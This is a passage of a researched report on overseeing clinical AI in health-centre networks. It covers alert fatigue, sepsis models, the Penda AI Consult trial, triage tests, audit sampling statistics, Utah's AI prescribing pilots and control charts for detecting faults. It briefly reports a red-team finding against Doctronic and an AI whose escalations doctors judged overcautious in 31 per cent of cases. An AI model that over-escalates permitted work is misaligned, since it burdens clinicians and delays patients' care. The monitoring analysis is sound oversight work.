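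Studies that link the number of alerts to how clinicians respond are more useful. The 2025 review cites Ancker and colleagues, who found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient encounter produced more of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* reports a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues, in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten. Slight and colleagues surveyed the nurses only once, so busier wards could explain some of the difference, and they relied partly on self-reports.

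One large American hospital in the 2025 review averaged 48 alerts per admission, and 92 per cent of them were clinically insignificant. It withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75 per cent fewer alerts, which clinicians accepted more readily. In the example network, 79 of the 86 daily alerts, also 92 per cent, are false.

Fatigue can cancel the benefit of a more cautious AI. Suppose an ill patient gets help only if the AI flags the case and the doctor acts on the alert. Then:

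share of ill patients helped = sensitivity × share of correct alerts acted on

If the AI sends 40 alerts a day and the doctor acts on every correct one, 80 per cent of the ill patients get help. At 86 alerts a day the AI catches 90 per cent, but if the doctor dismisses more than one correct alert in nine, fewer patients get help than with 40 alerts. Nobody seems to have measured how often doctors who supervise remote centres dismiss correct alerts.

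Clinicians put up with some false alarms. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports on interviews at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinician called false positives tolerable for more serious problems. Another often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis flag and could not remember ever catching a new case because of it.

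### A sepsis alert used in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a big American supplier of electronic health records, released software that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had tested it properly. When Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan did so in 2021, they found that it missed about two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients.

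The sepsis software had an AUC of 0.63, meaning a 63% chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in independent tests elsewhere. One likely weakness was that the software counted antibiotic orders as a sign of risk, so a score could rise after a doctor already suspected an infection.

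Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022, which hospitals train on their own records (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. At a cut-off that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the original.

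This is an improvement, but most of the alerts are still false. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make the remaining ones more accurate. The accuracy figures may also be somewhat too high, because doctors could see the alerts during the study, and an alert can prompt the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. According to Epic, more than 100 health organisations were still using the original version as of August 2025.

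The Michigan hospital needed a cut-off of 14 to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, even though both had tuned the software to their own patients. A single cut-off for 20 health centres would probably catch quite different shares of ill patients at each. The software also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Between 10 and 30 per cent of the sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria before they had a blood count, and a centre without a laboratory could not provide one.

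Wong and colleagues suggest having a bedside nurse check flagged patients, which would suit health centres. The example network's 86 alerts come to about four per centre per day. If the nurses could rule out half the false alarms without missing any ill patients, the doctor would receive 47 alerts instead of 86. Each nurse would spend a few minutes on patients who are still in the building.

### AI Consult: interrupting clinicians in Nairobi

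Penda Health's AI Consult is the best-studied attempt to make a medical AI interrupt at the right time. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's supervised internship, see Penda's patients. An early version of the tool gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60 per cent of visits. The later version runs in the background. Each time the clinician moves on from a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, it sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rates them green, yellow or red. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and opens a box that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can leave their decision unchanged.

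Penda had to experiment with when the software checked the record. At first it did so when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Staff also adjusted the threshold for alerts by rewording the model's instructions and adding examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, should trigger a red alert. Gaps in the patient's history triggered too many red alerts in testing, and Penda loosened the standard for recording history because clinicians could not have met it without documenting visits very differently.

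From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda, the county government and OpenAI, compared the two groups over 39,849 visits, with funding from OpenAI. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of 5,666 records. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 24 per cent) and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. Calculated from the published figures, the diagnostic error rate was about 29 per 100 visits with the tool and about 35 without it. The raters agreed only fairly well about what counted as an error. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of the AI group's patients and 4.3 per cent of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

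The red alerts did little at first. In the opening weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of the AI group's visits still had a red alert at the end, about the same as for the other clinicians, whose alerts the software recorded but did not show. Penda then made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues to promote it, coached people individually and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20 per cent in the AI group and stayed at 40 per cent in the other. In the first month, the reduction in diagnostic errors was also only 6 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13 minutes without it, and most of the difference came in visits where the software ran many checks.

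The alert colours did correspond to error rates. Raters found diagnostic errors in 46 per cent of visits that ended with a red alert for the diagnosis, 35 per cent of those with yellow and 21 per cent of those with green. But errors in one in five green visits are a lot, and a supervising clinician who saw only the red cases would miss them.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died in the group without the tool, after the software had recorded several red alerts without showing them. An infant in the AI group with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died in the early weeks, when red alerts did not always appear on screen. The software had recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw the advice. The advice itself did not cause harm in any of the 12 reported cases.

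The Kenyan randomised trial mentioned earlier tested this tool, and Nature Medicine published it on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjustment for clinician and clinic differences, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

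*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* also shows how clinicians responded to red alerts without coaching. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 284. Clinicians' freedom to disagree with the AI is a safeguard only when their disagreement is sound, and in this sample it was mostly unsound.

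All of this took place with a clinician beside the patient, so a red alert reached someone who could take the temperature again, ask another question or listen to the chest. In the one-doctor network, it would go to someone who knows only the record and has 19 other centres to look after. That doctor would also get far too many alerts. If 20 per cent of the example network's visits ended in red, as at Penda after weeks of coaching, the doctor would receive 160 cases a day, or more than 13 hours of work. Many of Penda's red alerts concerned incomplete records or poor prescriptions, so a network would need to define emergencies much more narrowly for alerts to a distant doctor.

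### Chatbots that rate emergencies too low

Under-triage is harder to study than false alarms because a missed case produces no alert. Researchers test chatbots on written cases with known answers instead. In February 2026, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* announced the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI had launched a month earlier. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues presented 60 cases in 16 versions each, varying details such as whether the symptoms sounded minor, and compared the 960 answers with urgency levels set by three physicians. The chatbot under-triaged 52 per cent of the emergencies and over-triaged 65 per cent of the non-urgent cases, as AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke. In one case of early respiratory failure,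 its explanation described the danger correctly, but it still advised the patient to wait, according to DHInsights.

The 52 per cent figure is less solid than it sounds. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it comes from 33 of 64 answers, all on variants of four written cases, two of severe asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They ran the four original cases on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in Australia, where they work.

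With the original instructions, which required one of four letters and banned follow-up questions, 17 per cent of the six models' answers under-triaged the patient. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the same cases read like a patient's own message and the models could reply freely. All of these free replies told the patient to get care the same day, but the scoring counted that advice as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "emergency department now". When the models had to answer the patient's message with a letter, the figure fell to 21 per cent.

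So a health network also needs to test the step between the AI's advice and the doctor's alert. If the AI writes "she should be seen today" and other software turns that into a routine appointment, the patient is under-triaged even though the AI's advice was reasonable. A few hours can matter, as the case of the stomach-pain patient in the g-AMIE study shows.

Measurements may also help. All eight under-triaged answers to the original prompt were about an asthma case that described only symptoms and history. When the description of the same illness included test results, all six models sent the patient to the emergency department every time. A nurse with a pulse oximeter, a clip that reads blood oxygen through the finger, could give an AI some of that information. But ChatGPT Health, given the same pair of cases, rated the one with test results as less urgent, so measurements don't guarantee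 correct triage.

A written case also gives the AI no new information, however good its questions are. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for patient-facing triage, is based on the premise that a single snapshot cannot show whether a system changes its advice as the patient reveals more. In the study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 60 per cent of the free replies made urgent care depend on something the patient should check or report. A frightened patient at home might not do this, but a nurse in a health centre can check straight away. This is a reason to expect fewer missed emergencies in health centres, though none of these tests included a nurse.

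### From the alert to the hospital

Suppose a nurse at one of the 20 centres sees a feverish baby who is vomiting and has low blood oxygen, and the AI alerts the doctor. If the software puts the case at the front of the queue, the doctor can open it as soon as the current review ends, but still cannot examine the baby.

A hands-on examination can decide the outcome. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, examined an infant with help from AI Consult. Through her stethoscope she heard a whoosh, a possible sign of a heart defect, and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the defect. Otherwise, she says, "That child would have just gone home." A distant doctor has to rely on someone else to examine the patient. The doctor can ask a nurse to count the baby's breaths for a full minute, look for skin pulling in between the ribs and see whether the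 baby will feed. Checking these signs takes only a little training, but hearing a heart murmur and judging what it means takes much more, and a community health worker may not be able to do it at all.

The connection may also fail. If each centre is offline 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, there is a 64 per cent chance at any given moment that at least one of the 20 is offline (1 − 0.95²⁰). With about seven correct alerts a day, roughly one every three working days would occur while its centre is offline. Video will often fail first and the phone may still work, so the doctor and nurse need each other's phone numbers. For the worst cases, the nurse also needs standing permission to give oxygen, start the first treatment and call an ambulance without an answer from the doctor.

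If the alert goes unanswered for 25 minutes, the call takes ten, the ambulance takes an hour to arrive and the drive takes 90 minutes, the baby reaches hospital just over three hours after the alert. The nurse could save 35 of those minutes by calling the ambulance at once and cancelling it if the doctor disagrees. A faster AI or doctor would not shorten the remaining two and a half hours. The AI Consult trial offers little guidance on such cases, because it excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care and took place in and around Nairobi.

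Distance also makes false alarms more harmful. A doctor who cannot rule out a serious illness over the phone will often send the patient to hospital. If that happened with a quarter of the 79 false alarms, about 20 people a day would make a long and possibly costly journey unnecessarily, nearly three times as many as the seven who needed it. After a few such trips, families may develop their own alert fatigue and stop going when the doctor tells them to.

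Some seriously ill patients are lost at each step between the AI's assessment and the hospital. Suppose the AI flags 90 per cent of them, the alert gets through for 95 per cent of those, the doctor makes the right decision for 90 per cent of the patients whose alerts arrive, and 80 per cent of the patients then reach hospital. Overall, 62 per cent of the seriously ill would get there, or about five of the eight ill patients a day. The percentages are invented, but the rates multiply in the same way in any network, and a service that reported only its AI's 90 per cent sensitivity would leave out most of the loss.

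The doctor therefore needs to know which patients reached the hospital. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and some of the sicker ones after a day, but only 39 per cent of the patients in the first study answered the eight-day call. Eight days is also far too long to wait to learn whether a patient sent to hospital got there. If the hospital has not confirmed the patient's arrival by the evening of the referral, the case should go back on the doctor's list, and someone at the centre should find out why.

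## Replacing full review with a sample

Approving every recommendation in the example network would take ten to twelve doctors, so a health service that begins that way will eventually want to stop. The usual plan is for a doctor to review every case at first, then move to retrospective audit of a sample if little goes wrong. How soon that is safe depends on how much evidence of safety a run of cases with few problems provides.

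### What a clean record proves

Suppose the AI makes a grave error, one that could kill or seriously injure a patient, in a fraction p of cases. If a doctor reviews n cases picked at random:

chance of at least one grave error among them = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If grave errors occur once in 1,000 cases, a sample of 250 has a 22 per cent chance of including at least one. The other 78 per cent of the time, the doctor would find nothing seriously wrong, and the service might then release an AI that makes four grave errors a week across the 20 centres.

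If the doctor finds no grave errors, the rule of three, used earlier for AMIE's 100 supervised chats, gives with 95 per cent confidence:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from its 5 per cent cut-off, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 250 clean reviews show only that the rate is below about 1.2 per cent, or 12 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean reviews.

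Both formulas hold only if the doctor recognises every grave error. If the doctor notices only half of them, which is quite possible given the experiments on automation bias, supporting the same claim takes 6,000 reviews in which the doctor finds no grave error.

| Reviews | Chance of including a one-in-1,000 error | Highest plausible rate if the doctor finds none | The same, if the doctor notices half |
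| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 3% | 6% |
| 250 | 22% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,250 | 71% | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 6,000 | 99.8% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

If the sample contains one grave error, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of reviews. The service would need about 4,700 reviews to support the same claim as 3,000 reviews with no grave errors.

One doctor could do this many reviews. At five minutes each, 3,000 would take about 31 working days and 6,000 about 63. During that time, the doctor could cover two or three centres under prior approval while the others waited to join.

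The harder problem is that the limit applies to the average error rate across all patients. If 1 per cent of patients come in with chest pain, 3,000 reviews include only about 30 of them, and finding no errors in 30 cases rules out only error rates above 10 per cent. The network sees about eight such patients a day. A doctor could review all of them in 40 minutes a day and reach 300 cases in about 38 working days. If those reviews found no errors, the limit for chest pain would fall to 1 per cent. The service could therefore stop checking sore throats long before it stops checking chest pain.

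### Sampling after the switch

Services often set the later audit as a percentage of cases, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases reviewed. If a service handles 300 cases a month and reviews 10 per cent of them, finding no errors in those 30 rules out only error rates above 10 per cent. The example network handles 16,000 cases in a month of 20 working days, so it would review 1,600 at the same percentage, and finding no errors would rule out rates above about 0.2 per cent.

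At that size the audit takes up much of the doctor's time. A 10 per cent audit takes 400 minutes a day, which is too long for a doctor who also has 200 minutes of escalated cases. A 5 per cent audit fits, with 80 minutes to spare.

An audit also prevents little harm directly. At one grave error per 1,000 cases, the network makes about 16 a month, and a 10 per cent sample would include one or two of them, after the patients had gone home. Sampling more heavily where errors are likely would include more of them. If a tenth of cases account for 80 per cent of the grave errors, reviewing half of those cases and 5 per cent of the rest takes about as many reviews as a flat 10 per cent sample but includes 41 per cent of the errors. The sample should also come mainly from cases the AI did not escalate, because no doctor has looked at those.

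### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest in writing such a transition into an official agreement. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend enforcement of certain state rules to let companies test AI for up to 12 months at a time. In October 2025 it reached an agreement with Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a network of doctors, and the service started in January 2026. The terms are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed although its title calls it a draft.

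Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the label against Surescripts, a national record of prescriptions, and escalates the case if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works, and whether the patient has side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses or overdue laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The AI is not allowed to start a medicine or change a dose, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point.

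The list began with 191 medicines, including psychiatric drugs, birth control and blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not strict, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally check with blood tests.

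The agreement moves from prior approval to retrospective audit in three phases.

| Phase | Cases | What a doctor reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later renewals | 5 to 10 per cent each month |

Published accounts differ on what the 250 refers to. In the signed agreement, it is 250 patients across all drugs. JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes 250 renewals for each drug class, which does not match the signed agreement but is close to the present rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the office has since changed the agreement so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's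 approval. The original drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups follow those classes, doctors must approve at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

The change makes the evidence much more relevant, because 250 good decisions about allergy tablets don't show that the AI is safe with blood thinners. But even if a group's 250 decisions contain no grave errors, the true rate of grave errors in that group could be as high as 1.2 per cent. The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

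### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The AI escalated the remaining 28 per cent of cases, and the doctors thought 31 per cent of those escalations were overcautious.

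Out of every 100 requests, the doctor and the AI agreed to renew about 66 and agreed that about 19 needed a doctor. The doctor was more cautious than the AI in about six and less cautious in about nine. The six where the doctor was more cautious matter most for safety, because in phase three those prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and describes the sample as small. The first doctor approved 91 per cent of the renewals the AI recommended. A second doctor looked only at cases where the first wanted more information, which raised the share approved by at least one doctor to 97 per cent. This second review could only raise the approval figure, and it could not catch mistakes that the AI and the first doctor both made. The state has since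 started an independent review.

The status update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page covers about the first three months. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the risk in the disputed cases from none to "minor-to-moderate". This is mildly reassuring, but it relies on the company's own ratings and on patients realising that a renewal harmed them.

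The update also mentions a report by an outside red team (testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave), which found potential vulnerabilities to users with hostile intent. The office replied that the safeguards greatly limit the danger to typical users and that hard stops prevent the AI from dispensing controlled substances. That may be right, but a review of ordinary cases cannot test it, because few ordinary patients try to trick the software. A service therefore needs red-team testing as well as case review.

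The office welcomed the AI's overcaution and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would weaken the evidence from earlier reviews, because those reviews tested a more cautious AI.

### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They objected that the state had not consulted them, and warned that patients who keep refilling medicines without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, had said at a March meeting that he was afraid nothing would happen "until we have some deaths", according to KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription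 program*.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before it started, that the board's role is advisory, and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The last point is a good answer for phase one, but it does not address the later phases, in which patients would get medicines before any doctor had looked at the request.

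Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor with a medical degree, told KUER that the state should suspend and redesign the programme, partly because flaws in how Doctronic collects data could limit what the state learns from the programme. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for stronger safeguards.

In its memorandum of 6 May, the office conceded that Surescripts records only dispensed medicines, not the blood tests, blood pressure readings or hospital notes that a full health record may contain. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video visit, but let them decline both. The office argued that requiring one or the other would exclude many of the people the service might help most, since by one estimate 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that ordinary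 renewals often involve little checking, as when a covering doctor works through a queue of requests or a pharmacist gives an emergency refill.

This comparison is partly fair, because many patients would otherwise get a hurried renewal or none at all. The office cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. But it concedes in the same memorandum that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot covers.

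The office proposed questions about bleeding before every refill of apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent blood clots, and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. Utah has also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list. The office and the board now have a joint working group.

### New pilots and acne prescriptions

Later agreements have firmer pass marks. Legion Health's AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must review its first 250 requests in advance and agree with the AI on more than 98 per cent, then review the next 1,000 afterwards and agree on more than 99 per cent. Doctronic's 91 per cent, or 97 per cent after a second opinion, would fail the first test.

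Even this test is lenient, because it allows four disagreements in 250. If doctors would disagree with an AI 3 per cent of the time in the long run, well outside the standard, the AI would still pass by luck about one time in eight. The test also counts a disagreement over a missing blood test the same as one over a dangerous renewal.

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots and outside evaluators for the programme (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two of the pilots resemble existing services and will reduce human review in stages. August AI will renew medicines for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will draft pelvic floor exercise plans that physical therapists check at first (Holland & Knight, 2026, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots*).

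The third goes further, because the AI starts treatment. Nolla Health's app scans the patient's face, scores the acne, takes a medical history and chooses among eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), doctors review prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out and for the next 400 in weekly batches, then check at least 10 per cent each month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews. Under the state's rules for this type of pilot, two independent doctors must approve each early prescription. To advance, the AI needs at least 95 per cent agreement and must not have missed any rule that blocks treatment, such as those for pregnancy or severe acne. A serious injury to a patient would return the service to full review.

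If a review of 500 patients found no grave errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6 per cent. That may be acceptable for acne creams, whose likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that an AI practising alone could meet the high standards he would set. His objection is stronger for blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding. Utah asks for 250 advance reviews in each of Doctronic's drug groups and 100 for acne cream, a small difference given how much more harm a blood thinner can do.

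Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months. Its agreement ran until October 2026, and the state describes any continuation as a separate decision. No extension or move to phase two appears to have been made public by early November. So far, Utah has tested prescription renewals only with prior approval, and there are no results yet from sampling.

### Agreement and correctness

Suppose a woman takes metformin for diabetes, and a hospital blood test last month found that her kidneys were failing, which can make the drug dangerous. She doesn't mention the test, and the Surescripts record doesn't include it. The AI recommends renewal, and the reviewing doctor, who sees only what the AI collected, agrees. The agreement rate goes up even though both are wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation, would raise the rate further.

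Disagreement does not prove that the AI made a mistake, either. In its proposal to the state, Doctronic cited its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its AI and the doctors gave the same leading diagnosis 81 per cent of the time. When they differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance better in 36 per cent of cases. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation for the licensing board, reports that the doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with one another. Even so, the AI and a doctor will miss the same things if they work from the same incomplete record.

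To measure correctness, a service has to compare the AI's decisions with decisions based on better information than the AI had. For renewals, doctors could take a random sample of a few hundred patients, obtain their full records and recent blood tests, and decide each case without seeing the AI's answer.

### Eye screening without a doctor's review

Researchers did something similar for diabetic eye disease, which led the American regulator to let software give results that no doctor checks. In a trial published in 2018, Michael Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with a few hours' training photographed their eyes. The software, then called IDx-DR, either referred the patient to an eye specialist or advised another test in 12 months.

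The researchers compared the software with a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which used wider, three-dimensional photographs and scans of the retina's layers, rather than with a doctor's reading of the same photographs. They set the pass marks in advance, at 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. The software achieved 87.2 and 90.7 per cent, and the Food and Drug Administration authorised it in April 2018. Abràmoff had founded the company that made and tested the software, but the fixed pass marks and the outside reading centre limited how much his interest could affect the result.

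The software missed about 25 of the 198 patients who had the disease. Regulators could accept this because the disease usually progresses slowly, patients return in a year, and many people with diabetes were not getting their eyes tested at all. For a missed case of meningitis, a return visit in a year would be too late.

The trial was also practical because 198 of the 819 patients in the analysis, nearly a quarter, had the disease. Perhaps 1 per cent of people who walk into a health centre are seriously ill, so finding 198 such patients would mean thoroughly examining about 20,000 people. The example network sees that many in 25 working days, but a service that is short of doctors could not examine them all. It could instead phone every patient after a few days and check hospital admissions and deaths, then have a doctor examine the original records of anyone who became seriously ill. This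 would miss patients who could not be reached or who never got to a hospital, but it would find errors that a doctor could not find by rereading the AI's notes.

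## Detecting failures across centres

Phoning patients and rereading the records of those who fell ill finds errors one patient at a time. Some failures show up only when someone compares many patients, and four kinds of failure can occur in a network of health centres.

A single wrong answer harms one patient, as when the AI mistakes a man's pneumonia for a cold. A fault at one centre affects many of its patients. The X-ray machine may need adjusting, the software may mishear the local dialect, or the patients may differ from those in the AI's training data. Drift is a decline in accuracy over months or years as patients, equipment, medical practice or the software change. A shared failure affects every centre at once, often after a software update.

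| Failure | What one record shows | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single wrong answer | Sometimes a contradiction | Careful reading, or the patient's later illness |
| Fault at one centre | Perhaps a poor image, often nothing | Comparing the centre with its own past and with other centres |
| Drift | Nothing | Comparing this month with last year |
| Shared failure | Usually nothing | Comparing all centres before and after the update |

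A doctor reading cases one by one can catch a wrong answer if the record contains evidence against it. Faults at one centre, drift and shared failures are harder to see this way because each wrong record can look normal. For example, if the software records "I can't keep water down" as "I don't drink much water", the doctor reads a false history that is still fluent and consistent.

A change in the number of alerts can reveal a failure, but mainly when the number rises. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes a breast-screening site that upgraded the software on its mammography system. The AI that read the images had not changed, but it began to flag nearly half of all scans for recall, three times as many as before. Staff noticed, and a new threshold fixed the problem. In the example network, a jump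 in escalations from 5 to 15 per cent would give the doctor ten hours of work in a day. An update that halved escalations would give the doctor a quieter day, which might be welcome and raise no suspicion.

### One bad centre among twenty

Suppose each centre sees 40 patients a day and the doctor audits 5 per cent of cases, or two per centre per day. The AI normally gives 2 per cent of patients wrong advice, mostly about minor matters. A fault at one centre raises this to 10 per cent, or four patients a day.

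The audit then finds an error there every five days on average (1 ÷ (2 × 0.10)). By that time, about 20 of the centre's patients have received wrong advice. If automation bias makes the doctor overlook half the errors, finding one takes ten days on average, and about 40 patients have received wrong advice by then.

The first error from the bad centre is not enough to identify it, because the 19 healthy centres also produce errors. They contribute 38 audited cases a day, which contain nearly four errors a week at the normal rate.

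A control chart can separate a real change from ordinary bad luck. It keeps a running score for each centre and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. In a cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, the points depend on how much better a case fits the faulty error rate than the normal one:

wrong case: ln(0.10 ÷ 0.02) ≈ +1.61

correct case: ln(0.90 ÷ 0.98) ≈ −0.085

Dividing both by 0.085 gives simpler numbers, so a wrong case adds 19 points and a correct one subtracts one. The score never falls below zero, so earlier good results cannot hide a later run of errors. With the limit at 40 points, three errors within about 20 audited cases set off the alarm.

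Detecting the failure at the bad centre takes 37 audited cases on average, or about 18 working days, and about 74 patients receive wrong advice in the meantime. A healthy centre sets off a false alarm about once in 500 working days, so with 20 charts running, one occurs somewhere in the network about every 25 working days.

After an alarm, the doctor could spend that day's audit time reading all 40 of the centre's cases. The chance that these include at least three errors is 78 per cent if the fault is real and 5 per cent if it is not.

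### Pooled samples and risky cases

The service could instead keep one chart for all 20 centres. If an update raises the error rate to 10 per cent everywhere, the pooled chart still needs 37 audited cases to raise an alarm, but with 40 audited cases arriving every day, the alarm comes within about a day. With separate charts, the first alarm would typically come after about four days, when some 320 patients had received wrong advice instead of 74.

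The pooled chart is nearly useless for detecting a fault at one centre, because such a fault raises the error rate of the whole network only from 2 to 2.4 per cent. Alarms would come about every 16 working days instead of every 25, and only one in five of the sampled errors would come from the bad centre. Both types of chart can use the same 40 audited cases, so running them together requires no extra auditing, although it produces more false alarms.

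A simulation supports monitoring each centre separately. In *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025) split data from 300 patients into four sites according to its source and added artificial drift to the AI's predictions. Pooled monitoring detected 55 per cent of the drifted batches. Monitoring each site against its own past results detected 86 per cent, with somewhat more false alarms. Comparing each site with the average of all sites detected 90 per cent, but raised false alarms in about a third of the batches without drift.

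Each centre therefore needs its own baseline, but a new centre does not have one. The researchers, several of whom work for the imaging company Quibim, tried starting with the shared average and gradually moving it towards the centre's own results. This caught 82 per cent. The method stops updating the baseline when it detects drift, so that a fault does not become part of what counts as normal.

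The doctor could also pick cases by risk. Suppose eight of the bad centre's 40 daily patients have an X-ray, and all four errors fall among them because the machine is faulty. If both audited cases come from those eight, the doctor finds an error in about a day instead of five. But if the speech software is at fault and the errors fall among the other 32 patients, the doctor will never find one this way. By auditing one case a day from each group, the doctor would find the X-ray fault in about two days and the speech fault in about eight.

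### Monitoring inputs and outputs

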